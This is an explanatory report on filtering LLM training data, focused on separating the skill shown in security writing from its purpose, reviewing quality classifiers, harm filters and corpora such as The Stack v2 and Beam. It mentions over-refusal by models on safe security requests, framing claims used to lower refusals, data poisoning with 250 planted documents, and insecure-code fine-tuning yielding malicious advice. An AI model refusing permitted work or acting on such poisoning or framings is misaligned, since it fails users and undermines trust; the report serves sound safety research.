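# Separating technical competence from harmful intent when curating training data

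## How training text is filtered, and why security writing is a hard case

Developers choose the text that a large language model learns from. Most of it comes from the public web, which contains textbooks and source code as well as spam, abuse and instructions for crime, so developers filter it before training. Some filters score quality, which roughly means whether a page is clear and informative enough to be worth learning from. Others flag dangerous content. On most subjects, developers can use both kinds of filter without trouble, because a gardening blog or an algebra textbook is plainly harmless.

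Security writing is harder to filter. Defenders study attacks and publish what they find, often with working attack code, and a criminal may write code that does the same thing equally well. A quality filter can then keep the criminal's tool because it is well written, while a danger filter drops the defender's report because it describes an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, states that systems that write functional code also help create malware. Anyone who assembles training data therefore has a practical reason to ask whether a filter can score the skill shown in a document separately from the document's purpose.

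### Where developers select data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Before this stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers remove duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge. The collection is too large for people to read, so developers use software that needs little enough computing power to run over all of it.

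Mid-training is a newer name for the period between general pretraining and the final stages. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more deliberately chosen mixture, heavy in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Developers select data more finely at this stage, either by raising or lowering the share of a whole subject or by scoring each document with a rater model and keeping the best. For Llama 3, for instance, Meta gave new datasets a 30% weight and kept 70% for its usual pretraining mixture.

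Post-training then shapes behaviour through fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. These datasets are small enough for people to label a sample by hand and check a classifier against it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how volunteers labelled samples for Apertus, an open model. The team compared several classifiers on those samples and used the best one, a model built on Qwen3-32B, to label the full fine-tuning set. Filtering decisions can differ between stages, so a team can strip attack code from its web crawl and still include security exercises in fine-tuning.

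### What the filters do, and what their mistakes cost

A quality classifier is a model that scores documents for usefulness as training text, so that developers can drop the low scorers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that such classifiers are valuable mainly for removing bad data at scale, and much less for selecting a small elite subset. For security writing, avoiding a very low score therefore matters more than earning a high one, so a terse vulnerability write-up can be kept even if it doesn't resemble a textbook, as long as it doesn't score as junk.

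A harm filter is a word list, scanner or model that removes documents judged dangerous or offensive. Word lists are the crudest of these. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) point out that moderation tools may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm". They sort web pages into Safe, Topical (neutral discussion of a harmful subject) and Toxic (text with harmful intent). In the web collections they examined, 2.1–4.1% of pages were Toxic and 3.4–10.6% were Topical. A careless filter would therefore probably remove more neutral discussion than harmful text.

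Most such filters give each document a score and remove it if the score passes a threshold, which someone has to choose. When Mendu and colleagues tuned older tools for comparison, they chose 0.4 for one and 0.05 for another. A stricter threshold keeps fewer harmful documents (false negatives) but removes more harmless ones (false positives).

Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of removed pages that deserved removal, and recall is the share of pages deserving removal that the filter caught. HarmFormer, the filter model that Mendu and colleagues trained, reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on Toxic pages, so about 12 in every 100 removals were mistakes and 19 in every 100 toxic pages got through. For illegal activities, a category that includes hacking in their scheme, precision drops to 0.77 and recall to 0.75. Many of the false positives were pages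 that only reported a harm, much as a security incident report does.

The filter is probably even less accurate than these numbers suggest. Mendu and colleagues kept only some of the safe pages when they built their dataset. On a raw crawl, where safe pages vastly outnumber toxic ones, a larger share of removals would be mistakes. The labels also came from GPT-4, and the team checked its prompt against 491 pages labelled by two experts. Only 21 of those pages were toxic examples of illegal activity, too few to tell us much about how accurately it labels hacking in particular.

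When developers filter security text, a false positive may remove knowledge that defenders need, and a false negative leaves in attack knowledge that the developer wanted out. Tu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a related task, removing test questions from training data: over-aggressive filtering weakens the model's general ability, incomplete filtering inflates its test scores, and no theoretically best compromise exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful instance from datasets this large, and gives coding as its example of a skill with high legitimate value and obvious offensive use. Even a small residue can matter, at least if someone planted it. The report cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce undesired outputs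 on specific prompts. Ordinary leftover exploit code may well be less potent, since it was not designed to have that effect.

### The vocabulary of security writing

An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to cause unauthorised effects. A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two more sharply in *CyberDualEval*, a benchmark of 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities. They keep "exploit" for code that achieves an attacker's goal. Their example is a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. A security analysis explains the faulty error handling, a proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker, and a public exploit gives an attacker remote control of an affected server. They also warn that public repositories use the two words inconsistently, so a filter cannot rely on a file's label.

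Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to recover hidden text called the flag.

Malware is surprisingly hard to define. NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines it as software that compromises a system by performing an unauthorised function. The glossary gives "malicious code" as a synonym, but defines that as code "intended to perform an unauthorized function". Much of the difficulty with filtering comes from this difference between what software does and what someone meant it to do.

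Dual-use means useful for both protective and harmful ends. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, pairs offensive skills with their defensive counterparts. For example, it pairs reconnaissance with threat intelligence, and malware development with security tool development.

### Craftsmanship and purpose

This report distinguishes a document's craftsmanship from its purpose. Craftsmanship is how correct, clear, complete and informative the document is, whatever it is for. Purpose is what the document is meant to bring about, judged only from its text, framing or source, because a filter cannot observe the author's state of mind. Classifying documents as well or poorly made, and as harmful or benign in purpose, gives four categories.

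| | Good craftsmanship | Poor craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| **Protective purpose** | A clear guide to secure coding | A beginner's muddled post about securing a home server |
| **Harmful purpose** | Polished ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files), with tidy structure and helpful comments | Malware that crashes before it does anything |

An ideal quality classifier would keep the left column and an ideal harm filter would keep the top row, so a developer who ran both would keep only the secure-coding guide. Mistakes happen when a tool built for one axis responds to the other. If a quality classifier marks down attack vocabulary, good defensive writing is removed and recorded only as low quality. If a harm filter lets through anything with a professional tone, the ransomware has a fair chance of staying. The broken malware is an odd case because it hurts nobody as it stands, but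 its purpose is plain and a reader could learn from it or repair it.

### One proof of concept in three places

Ransomware is usually easy to recognize as harmful because it contains a demand for money. A proof of concept often contains no such sign of intent. Suppose a short program makes one outdated version of a web server reveal a line of private text, then prints that line and stops. The server's maker publishes the program in an advisory, alongside the patch, so that customers can check whether their machines are at risk. A university lecturer copies it into a course for students to run against a practice machine. Then someone posts it on a criminal forum under a list of firms that have not installed the patch.

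The code is identical in all three places and shows the same skill in each, so only the context shows what each copy is for. A classifier that receives only the code must give all three copies the same score. Improving the classifier wouldn't help, because its input lacks the information that distinguishes them.

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has faced this problem in practice. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's proof of concept for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft Exchange servers. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Chinese state-sponsored groups were using the flaws to break into those servers. After widespread criticism of the removal, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed separating "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research". Under its standing policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*,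 GitHub allows dual-use content and assumes good intentions, but forbids direct support of unlawful attacks. Where abuse becomes very widespread, it may restrict a particular copy, usually by putting it behind a login and, where feasible, only for a time, so access to a file can change even when its contents don't.

The same policy treats npm, GitHub's registry of ready-to-install packages, as a place for running code rather than for research, so where code is posted also matters. GitHub also recommends that owners describe harmful content in a disclaimer, in the code's comments or in the project's README file. Anyone who collects the code files one by one will miss a disclaimer in the README.

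The text around a passage can misrepresent its intent. Saebo and colleagues added short framings to the start of 50 of their tasks, in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. The framings barely changed the responses of three of the five AI models they tested. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without a framing and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, helped with fewer of the safe requests when a framing was added. These were requests to finished models, not training documents, but a claim of good intentions is just as easy to write on a web page.

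### Operational detail and topic are separate again

A text's operational detail, meaning how directly someone can act on it, is a separate property from its purpose, so the most usable attack code is not necessarily the most malicious. A defender may need a complete exploit to confirm that a patch works, while a criminal's boast may contain no usable information.

Saebo and colleagues measure something close to this with a four-level scale. At level 1, a proof of concept shows only that the flaw is reachable. At level 2, it gives an attacker a limited effect, and at level 3, a strong and reusable means of exploitation. At level 4, it produces the unauthorised result or would need only trivial changes to do so. To test the scale, they asked two AI models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with a level 4 example, up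 from 15 without one, and on 17 of 24 with a level 3 example, up from 14. The samples are small, but the scale seems to track how much work remains for an attacker.

Even specialists often disagree about where a document belongs on the scale. Three security experts rated every task, and any two of them agreed on the level only 52.5% of the time. For their main results, Saebo and colleagues set the threshold between levels 2 and 3, counting the lower two levels as safe. Pairs of experts agreed 82.4% of the time on which side of this threshold a task fell.

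Topic is the easiest property of a text to detect but the least useful for filtering. A news story about ransomware, a guide to recovering from it and the ransomware itself share a subject and many of the same words. Mendu and colleagues list "ethical hacking tutorials" as Topical, to be kept, but their sample page, an explainer from IBM, is an easy case. A tutorial with working attack code has the same topic and protective purpose but far more operational detail, and none of their three labels is specific to it. Cisco (2025), in a security framework for AI products, groups malware and exploits under a single type of harmful content and concedes that the line between education and enablement "can be subtle".

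### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Filtering training text may change a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, or its dispositions, which are what it tends to do by default, such as refusing, helping, deceiving or sabotaging. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, lists offensive cyber skills among capabilities and puts the "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways" on a separate list of propensities, another word for dispositions.

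Tests suggest that a model's technical competence and harmful intent can vary independently. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, finds general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities can perform differently because their propensities differ. However, the traits it measures, such as risk aversion and introversion, are only distantly related to cybercrime.

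In security, people can easily mistake a model's refusal for a lack of skill. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with only 37.6% of the safe requests in *CyberDualEval*, the lowest rate of any model tested, but among the requests it accepted whose results could be checked, it succeeded on 78.1%. A refusal also may not come from the model itself. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals for models available only through their makers' services, and 99.5% of them came from the provider's content filters or from an automatic switch to another model, so these counts reflect the provider's service far more than what the model learned in training.

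The evidence on training data divides the same way. Researchers who remove a subject from pretraining data mostly measure what the model can no longer do. Bengio and colleagues consider such removal promising against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, and less so against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Fine-tuning studies more often measure conduct. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. No test of hacking skill would have detected this change in disposition.

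## What quality classifiers and harm filters measure

A filter's score depends on the examples or instructions its makers trained it with. A score labeled "quality" or "harm" may not track the skill or intent behind a document. Finding out what a filter measures requires looking at how its makers built it and how it scores documents that are skilled but harmful, or clumsy but benign.

### FineWeb-Edu: learning from a language model's grades

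Two open projects each published an English quality classifier in 2024. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) calls them "widely used" and trains new classifiers to reproduce their scores in about 100 other languages. The new classifiers will therefore also fail to measure anything the English ones don't.

One quality classifier selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that the team had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 random pages from FineWeb, a web crawl of 15 trillion tokens. The model graded each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading the whole crawl this way would have cost far too much, so the team used the grades to train a smaller model. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents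 its content. A linear regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict the grade. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages, tested it on the other 50,000, and ran it over the whole crawl. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept every page that scored 3 or more.

A threshold of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so raising it by one point removes about 4 trillion tokens. The stricter selection produced better models. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

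The classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 82% on the held-back pages. The team counted Llama's grades as the correct answers, so this score measures how closely the classifier matches Llama, not how well either of them judges a page.

The grading prompt awards points for qualities such as educational relevance, coherence and clear style. None of its criteria concerns harm or the author's aims. The closest is a point for pages "appropriate for educational use". A grader might mark down a malware tutorial on that criterion, but nobody could tell the reason from the lower score. The prompt also rewards material suited to primary and grade school, and withholds points from pages whose concepts are too advanced. The team included this because the grader might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A vulnerability analysis written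 for specialists would probably lose points for its difficulty, whether a defender or a criminal wrote it.

The classifier doesn't seem to remove technical text in general. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted program code somewhat better than the one trained on FineWeb, though it predicted Wikipedia's computing articles slightly worse.

### DCLM: learning from chosen examples

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) used a simpler method without grades. It trained fastText, a fast and basic text classifier, to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages, using about 200,000 of each. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. DCLM then scored the crawl with this classifier and kept the 10% of documents that most resembled the good examples.

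The choice of good examples made a large difference. A model trained on the selected text averaged 41.0 over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When Wikipedia supplied the good examples instead, the average was 35.7. "Quality" here means resemblance to a helpful answer, and the team chose this definition because it gave the best models.

Quality classifiers measure something slightly different from what people mean by quality. The DCLM team asked 16 AI students and professors to label about 500 documents as good or bad training text. One filter, which asked a language model whether each document was helpful, matched these labels better than the fastText filters did (about 82% against 73%, where guessing would score 50%), yet it produced a worse model than several of them. The instructions also told the annotators to check for harmful content while judging usefulness,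 so their single label mixes usefulness with harm, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

### Resemblance is a poor guide to correctness

GPT-3's developers had used the same approach earlier, with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as the good examples. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood features together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

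Topic and style had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality. They found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English-language exam, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement) and depended far more on which question the student had answered.

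This filter hardly detects correctness, which is part of craftsmanship. The study didn't test security writing, but the same biases would plausibly lower its scores. A researcher's first-person account of finding a flaw could score below a vendor's press release about the same flaw, even if the account is more accurate.

### Scoring several properties separately

One remedy for a score that mixes several things is to use more scores. For *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) rated text on four properties: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They showed GPT-3.5 two texts at a time and asked which had more of a given property, because comparisons proved more reliable than grades. In a small test, the rankings from comparisons had a correlation of 0.79 with the researchers' own ranking, against 0.61 for grades.

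They then trained a model to turn the comparisons into scores. If text A has score *s*_A and text B has score *s*_B, the probability that B wins the comparison is

σ(*s*_B − *s*_A),

where σ converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Wettig and colleagues tested which properties help by training small language models on text selected by each score. Selecting for educational value raised average results on ten tasks by 1.8 points over random selection, while selecting for writing style raised them by only 0.1.

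None of the four properties concerns a text's purpose. Wettig and colleagues noticed that code files with comments and documentation scored higher on style, which would presumably benefit well-documented ransomware as much as a well-documented backup tool. They also applied the scores to web pages on which people describe themselves. Selecting for writing style kept 10% of these pages overall, but 8% of those by self-described hackers and 9% of those by system administrators. The gaps are small, and "hacker" can mean many things, but the results suggest that selecting for style may exclude slightly more of the writing from communities that write about security.

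Later systems measure more properties of each document, but purpose is still not one of them. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that records quality, knowledge density, difficulty, style and subject, and groups documents by their combination of values instead of adding the values up. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) reports that such properties are often correlated, which biases a combined score and makes the selected text less diverse. Correlation could also be a problem for a purpose score. If the score mostly rose and fell with operational detail, it would reveal little about intent, even though it would look like a separate measurement.

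The Topical and Toxic labels of Mendu and colleagues come closest to measuring a page's purpose, but they depend partly on operational detail. For example, the definition of Toxic includes "detailed guides for financial fraud" under illegal activities, so a vague page with the same aim might not be labeled Toxic.

The result also depends heavily on which model applies the labels. Mendu and colleagues' prompt caught 79% of the toxic pages in their expert-labelled set with GPT-4 Omni, 55% with Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with Gemma 2 27B, and 3% with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The team had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni, so the drop with other models is unsurprising, but it means that a written definition of harmful intent doesn't determine what a filter will measure.

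Other projects score danger directly, including Safety Pretraining, Token Inoculation and developers' filters for biology and weapons. But a dangerous document may still have a protective purpose.

### Quality and toxicity filters have different effects

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested quality and toxicity filters by training 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same text. For quality, they used the classifier used for Google's PaLM model, which compares web pages with Wikipedia, books and selected websites. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to find a comment profane, insulting or threatening.

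Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher on quality than less toxic ones. Books probably explain much of this, since they contain carefully edited sentences along with swearing and sex. Code, academic papers and biomedical text scored low on quality, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a quality filter may remove a lot of useful specialist writing.

Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4, a public web collection, improved models' average performance on question answering by 2.5%. Quality filtering also made models better at recognising toxic text but more likely to write it. Toxicity filtering made them less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it. The strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39% of the collection, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, although some of that loss may come from having less training text. The models best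 at recognising toxicity were those trained after the researchers removed the *least* toxic documents.

A filter can therefore improve a model's capability while making its disposition worse, and a developer who tests only one will miss the effect on the other. The reason is unclear. It can't simply be that models learn bad behaviour from good writing, because removing the highest-quality text also made them more likely to write toxic text. The models tested were also small and date from 2023.

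The larger limitation for security writing is that toxicity scores mostly measure tone. A rude forum post explaining how to install a patch could score as toxic, while a courteous guide to breaking into a bank might not. Longpre and colleagues show that quality and toxicity scores measure different things, but neither measures a text's purpose.

### Using harmful language and mentioning it

People who oppose harmful material often have to repeat it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who says that vaccines alter DNA uses the claim, while someone who quotes it to correct it only mentions it. Likewise, a security report that reproduces a fraudulent email to warn readers only mentions the email's words.

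Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They collected hateful or false statements, each paired with a reply that challenged it, and asked models to classify each text as use or mention. GPT-4, the best of the three models tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

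These mistakes also affected ordinary moderation. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 to detect hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose use of language it had misjudged, against 4.5% of those it had judged correctly. Certain words seemed to trigger the errors. GPT-4 was more likely to label replies as misinformation if they contained "mRNA" or "vaccine", and more likely to pass replies with blunt words such as "fake" or "lying". A calm, technical correction was therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged than an angry one. Security reports may face the same problem, since most of them are calm and technical.

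GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer replies after Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction between using harmful language and mentioning it, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, the share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 4.2%.

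Current models may well do better than GPT-4, which is now old, but developers can rarely afford to run a large model with step-by-step reasoning over trillions of tokens. The filters they run on a whole crawl are closer in size to the study's small classifiers, which did worse. Two popular hate-speech tools wrongly flagged more than 20% of the replies, and a small fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

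The comparison with security is imperfect because a false claim about vaccines is much less persuasive inside a correction, while an exploit printed in a defender's report still works if someone copies it. Distinguishing use from mention would help a filter judge a document's purpose, but not how much operational detail the document contains.

### No direct test on security writing

None of these studies reports how a filter performs on a labelled set of exploits, penetration-testing guides and security research. The closest results are Mendu and colleagues' accuracy figures for illegal activities in general and the 8% of hackers' pages that Wettig and colleagues kept. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) checked its classifiers by hand on the 25 highest- and 25 lowest-scoring samples, to confirm that the best were informative and well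 structured and the worst were not. This check would not show whether an informative, well-structured page was malicious.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a quality score and a purpose score would work together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 security documents:

- 600 are skilled and benign
- 100 are skilled and harmful
- 200 are poor and benign
- 100 are poor and harmful

The developer first applies a quality filter that removes every poor document and keeps every skilled one. The developer then applies a purpose filter that correctly classifies 90% of benign documents and 90% of harmful ones.

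| | Benign | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After the quality filter | 600 | 100 | 14.3% |
| After the purpose filter as well | 540 | 10 | 1.8% |

Even a perfect quality filter does little to reduce the harmful share, and it helps at all only because harmful documents in this example are more often badly made (half of them, against a quarter of the benign ones). If criminals and defenders wrote equally well, the share would stay at 20%, and if criminals wrote better, it would rise. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the purpose filter, which would bring the harmful share down to 2.7% if used alone on the original 1,000 documents.

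The purpose filter also loses 60 skilled, benign documents while removing 90 harmful ones. The example assumes that these mistakes are spread evenly across the benign documents, which is probably too optimistic. The false positives that Mendu and colleagues found were mostly pages reporting a harm, and those that Gligorić and colleagues found clustered around particular words. If a real purpose filter made its mistakes mainly on working code, the 60 lost documents would include many that defenders most need.

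When harmful documents are rare, a larger share of the documents a filter removes are benign. Suppose the developer runs the same purpose filter on 10,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful. It removes 90 of the harmful documents, but also 10% of the 9,900 benign ones, which is 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 removed documents, or 8.3%, are harmful, compared with 60% in the first example. The filter's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more benign documents for it to misclassify. For even half of the removed documents to be harmful, the filter would have to correctly keep about 99.1% of the benign ones.

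The filter is still useful, since only 10 harmful documents remain among 8,920. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what the 990 discarded documents contain. A developer can easily replace ordinary web pages, but the only public analysis of a particular flaw may be irreplaceable.

### The censorship objection

A filter that recognises what a document is for could, if trained on different labels, recognise criticism of a government. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this objection to alignment methods in general, including filtering pretraining data, in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They argue that a keyword list can remove a particular event from the training text, while a filter built on a language model can remove a whole viewpoint and is getting easier to build. Filtering pretraining data also has the deepest effect, because a model can't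 reproduce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later.

Ball and Hackemann argue that this is already happening. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies use lists of politically sensitive keywords to screen their training data. They also cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training. Security research would also be an easy target, since a company or spy agency may have its own reasons to call exposing a flaw harmful.

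Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because they think it prevents serious harm. They also consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments can already ban models they dislike and democracies have laws against abuse. The argument about bans is weak because people notice when a government bans a model, while a gap in the training data is very hard to see. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that legal protection depends on governments being willing and able to enforce it. They propose disclosure to independent auditors, better tests for suppressed information, and competition between models.

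Developers who give up purpose filters will mostly fall back on cruder ones, which already block legitimate speech. Gligorić and colleagues found that this happens to people who answer hate and misinformation. A filter that judged purpose accurately would block less of their speech and less of what security researchers write. This argument only covers developers who mean well. A censor would gain the same precision, and outsiders would struggle to detect the censorship unless the developer published its labels and a sample of what it had removed.

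## How published corpora treat exploit code and penetration-testing material

Few developers publish a sample of what their filters removed, so outsiders mostly learn how a project treated attack code from dataset papers, technical reports and dataset cards (the descriptions that accompany a download). The teams described below chose documents by topic or source, matched files against known malware, or used a model to grade documents, but none reports scoring a document's purpose.

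### The malware scan of The Stack v2

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an early, simple malware filter. Before training StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, the team ran the open-source antivirus scanner ClamAV over The Stack v2, a large collection of public source code. ClamAV compares each file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

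Public code may contain very little malware, or the scan may have missed most of it. The paper reports no recall figure, so readers can't tell which. The team left out signatures that their publisher considered prone to false positives, accepting that they would miss some malware to avoid losing harmless code. They also scanned only source code, notebooks, proposed code changes and discussions of bugs, and not documentation or answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, which can also contain working code.

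A signature match shows only that someone has already catalogued a pattern in the file, so the scan doesn't measure how well the code is written or what it is for. It would probably remove an old virus that a researcher had stored for study and pass a new exploit that a criminal wrote last week.

Deduplication, another step in the same pipeline, may matter more for conveying what the code is for. When several repositories contain nearly identical files, the team keeps one copy, preferring the repository with more stars and forks, which are rough signs of popularity. If a proof of concept appears in both a respected researcher's popular project and an obscure criminal one, the team keeps the researcher's copy. Each training example is a whole repository, so it may also include a README that explains the exploit's purpose.

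### What Beam excluded, and what its test results can't show

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more ambitious exclusion. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model with public weights, so anyone can download and modify it. The company says it curates training data to exclude "operational offensive-cyber content", such as exploit corpora, malware source code and operational tradecraft.

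These examples describe types of material and how usable it is, so the exclusion would seem to cover a penetration tester's exploit collection as well as a criminal's. The report doesn't say what test the company used to identify such material, how much it removed, or at which stage of training. The section on pretraining filters mentions only duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and the company promises there to detect individual harms in future. The company may have applied the cyber exclusion at a later stage, or only to some sources.

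Reflection built its quality classifier separately and tried to keep a document's subject from distorting the score. It tested classifiers on a small set of hand-picked web pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good document above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. Reflection's classifier reached 0.91, compared with 0.65 for DCLM's and 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu's. The report gives no separate figure for the taboo documents, so the result is only weak evidence that the classifier can recognise good writing in an unpleasant text. Still, a developer who wanted to judge skill and danger separately would start with two tools like these.

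Reflection measured Beam's hacking ability with 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a security-testing company. Beam worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges among the models compared, but failed the single expert one. The two best models solved 31 of the 50.

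Beam can exploit software but trails the leading models. These results don't show whether the exclusion worked, because Reflection reports no second version of Beam trained on the excluded material. The other models differ from Beam in size, data and training method, any of which could explain the gap. Reflection also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests. A challenge counts as solved only when the model produces the flag, so any refusal would lower the score without showing a lack of skill. The software that let Beam run commands also wasn't tuned for security work, and Reflection expects better software to raise the score.

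Developers don't necessarily exclude the same subjects. The Beam report mentions no data exclusion for biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI did the reverse with gpt-oss, its open-weight models from 2025, disclosing a filter for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for hacking. A developer may use a filter without disclosing it.

### Quality rules that remove security writing by accident

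Language filters can also remove security material unintentionally. Security pages are full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so a program that detects English may misclassify them. The FineWeb team keeps only pages that such a program scores at 0.65 or higher. While building Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's language model for security work, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues found that this threshold would exclude useful text such as the descriptions in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, 2025).

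The team then tested its filters on 1,000 documents from its crawl. A strong language model labelled each document for writing quality and relevance to security, and the team compared the labels with each filter's decisions. Some filters removed pages from CVE and MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the team dropped most of its simple quality rules. This is one of the few published checks of quality filters on security writing, although the team gives no error rate for it.

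Reflection found a similar effect on technical writing in general when it applied a widely used set of web-cleaning rules to the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in each subject, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Losses in security writing may be smaller, but that figure is far higher than the 0.009% of files that the malware scan removed from The Stack v2. A developer who never mentions cybersecurity may therefore have removed much defensive writing through ordinary cleaning while keeping short, tidy exploit code.

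### Corpora that include attack material on purpose

Teams that build models for security work want the material that Reflection excludes. The WhitzardAgent Team's *CyberSecurity-100B* (2026) is a dataset for further training general models. Despite its name, it holds about 4.4 billion English tokens, drawn mainly from Nemotron-CC-v2, a large filtered web crawl. *SecureBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco model for searching and classifying security documents. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) adapts two general models to security through mid-training.

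| Project | How the team chose text | Attack material it kept |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberSecurity-100B* | Keywords, then a relevance classifier and a rule-based quality score | Exploit write-ups and proof-of-concept code |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (Kassianik and colleagues) | About 800 keywords, then a relevance classifier | Documents on attackers' techniques, repeated to give them more weight |
| SecureBERT 2.0 (Aghaei and colleagues) | Keywords and small topic classifiers | Exploitation techniques and examples of vulnerable code |
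| MiST (Ovadia and colleagues) | Expert-vetted sources, then a model's grades for the training text derived from them | Catalogues of attack patterns and tests that imitate attackers |

The relevance classifiers all measure topic. Kassianik and colleagues trained their classifier on 26,000 documents that Google's Gemini had labelled as related or unrelated to cybersecurity, and it reached an F1 score of 0.924. The classifier would presumably treat a ransomware author's notes and an incident responder's report alike, since both are about security.

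*CyberSecurity-100B* comes closer to separate measurements, because it gives every document one score for relevance and another for quality. The best tier requires at least 0.93 for relevance and 0.75 for quality. However, the pipeline raises the quality score of technical documents that contain code, and exploit code is one of the types it detects. A write-up with a working exploit could therefore score higher than the same write-up without one. The quality score would then reflect operational detail as well as craftsmanship, and neither score would reveal a harmful purpose.

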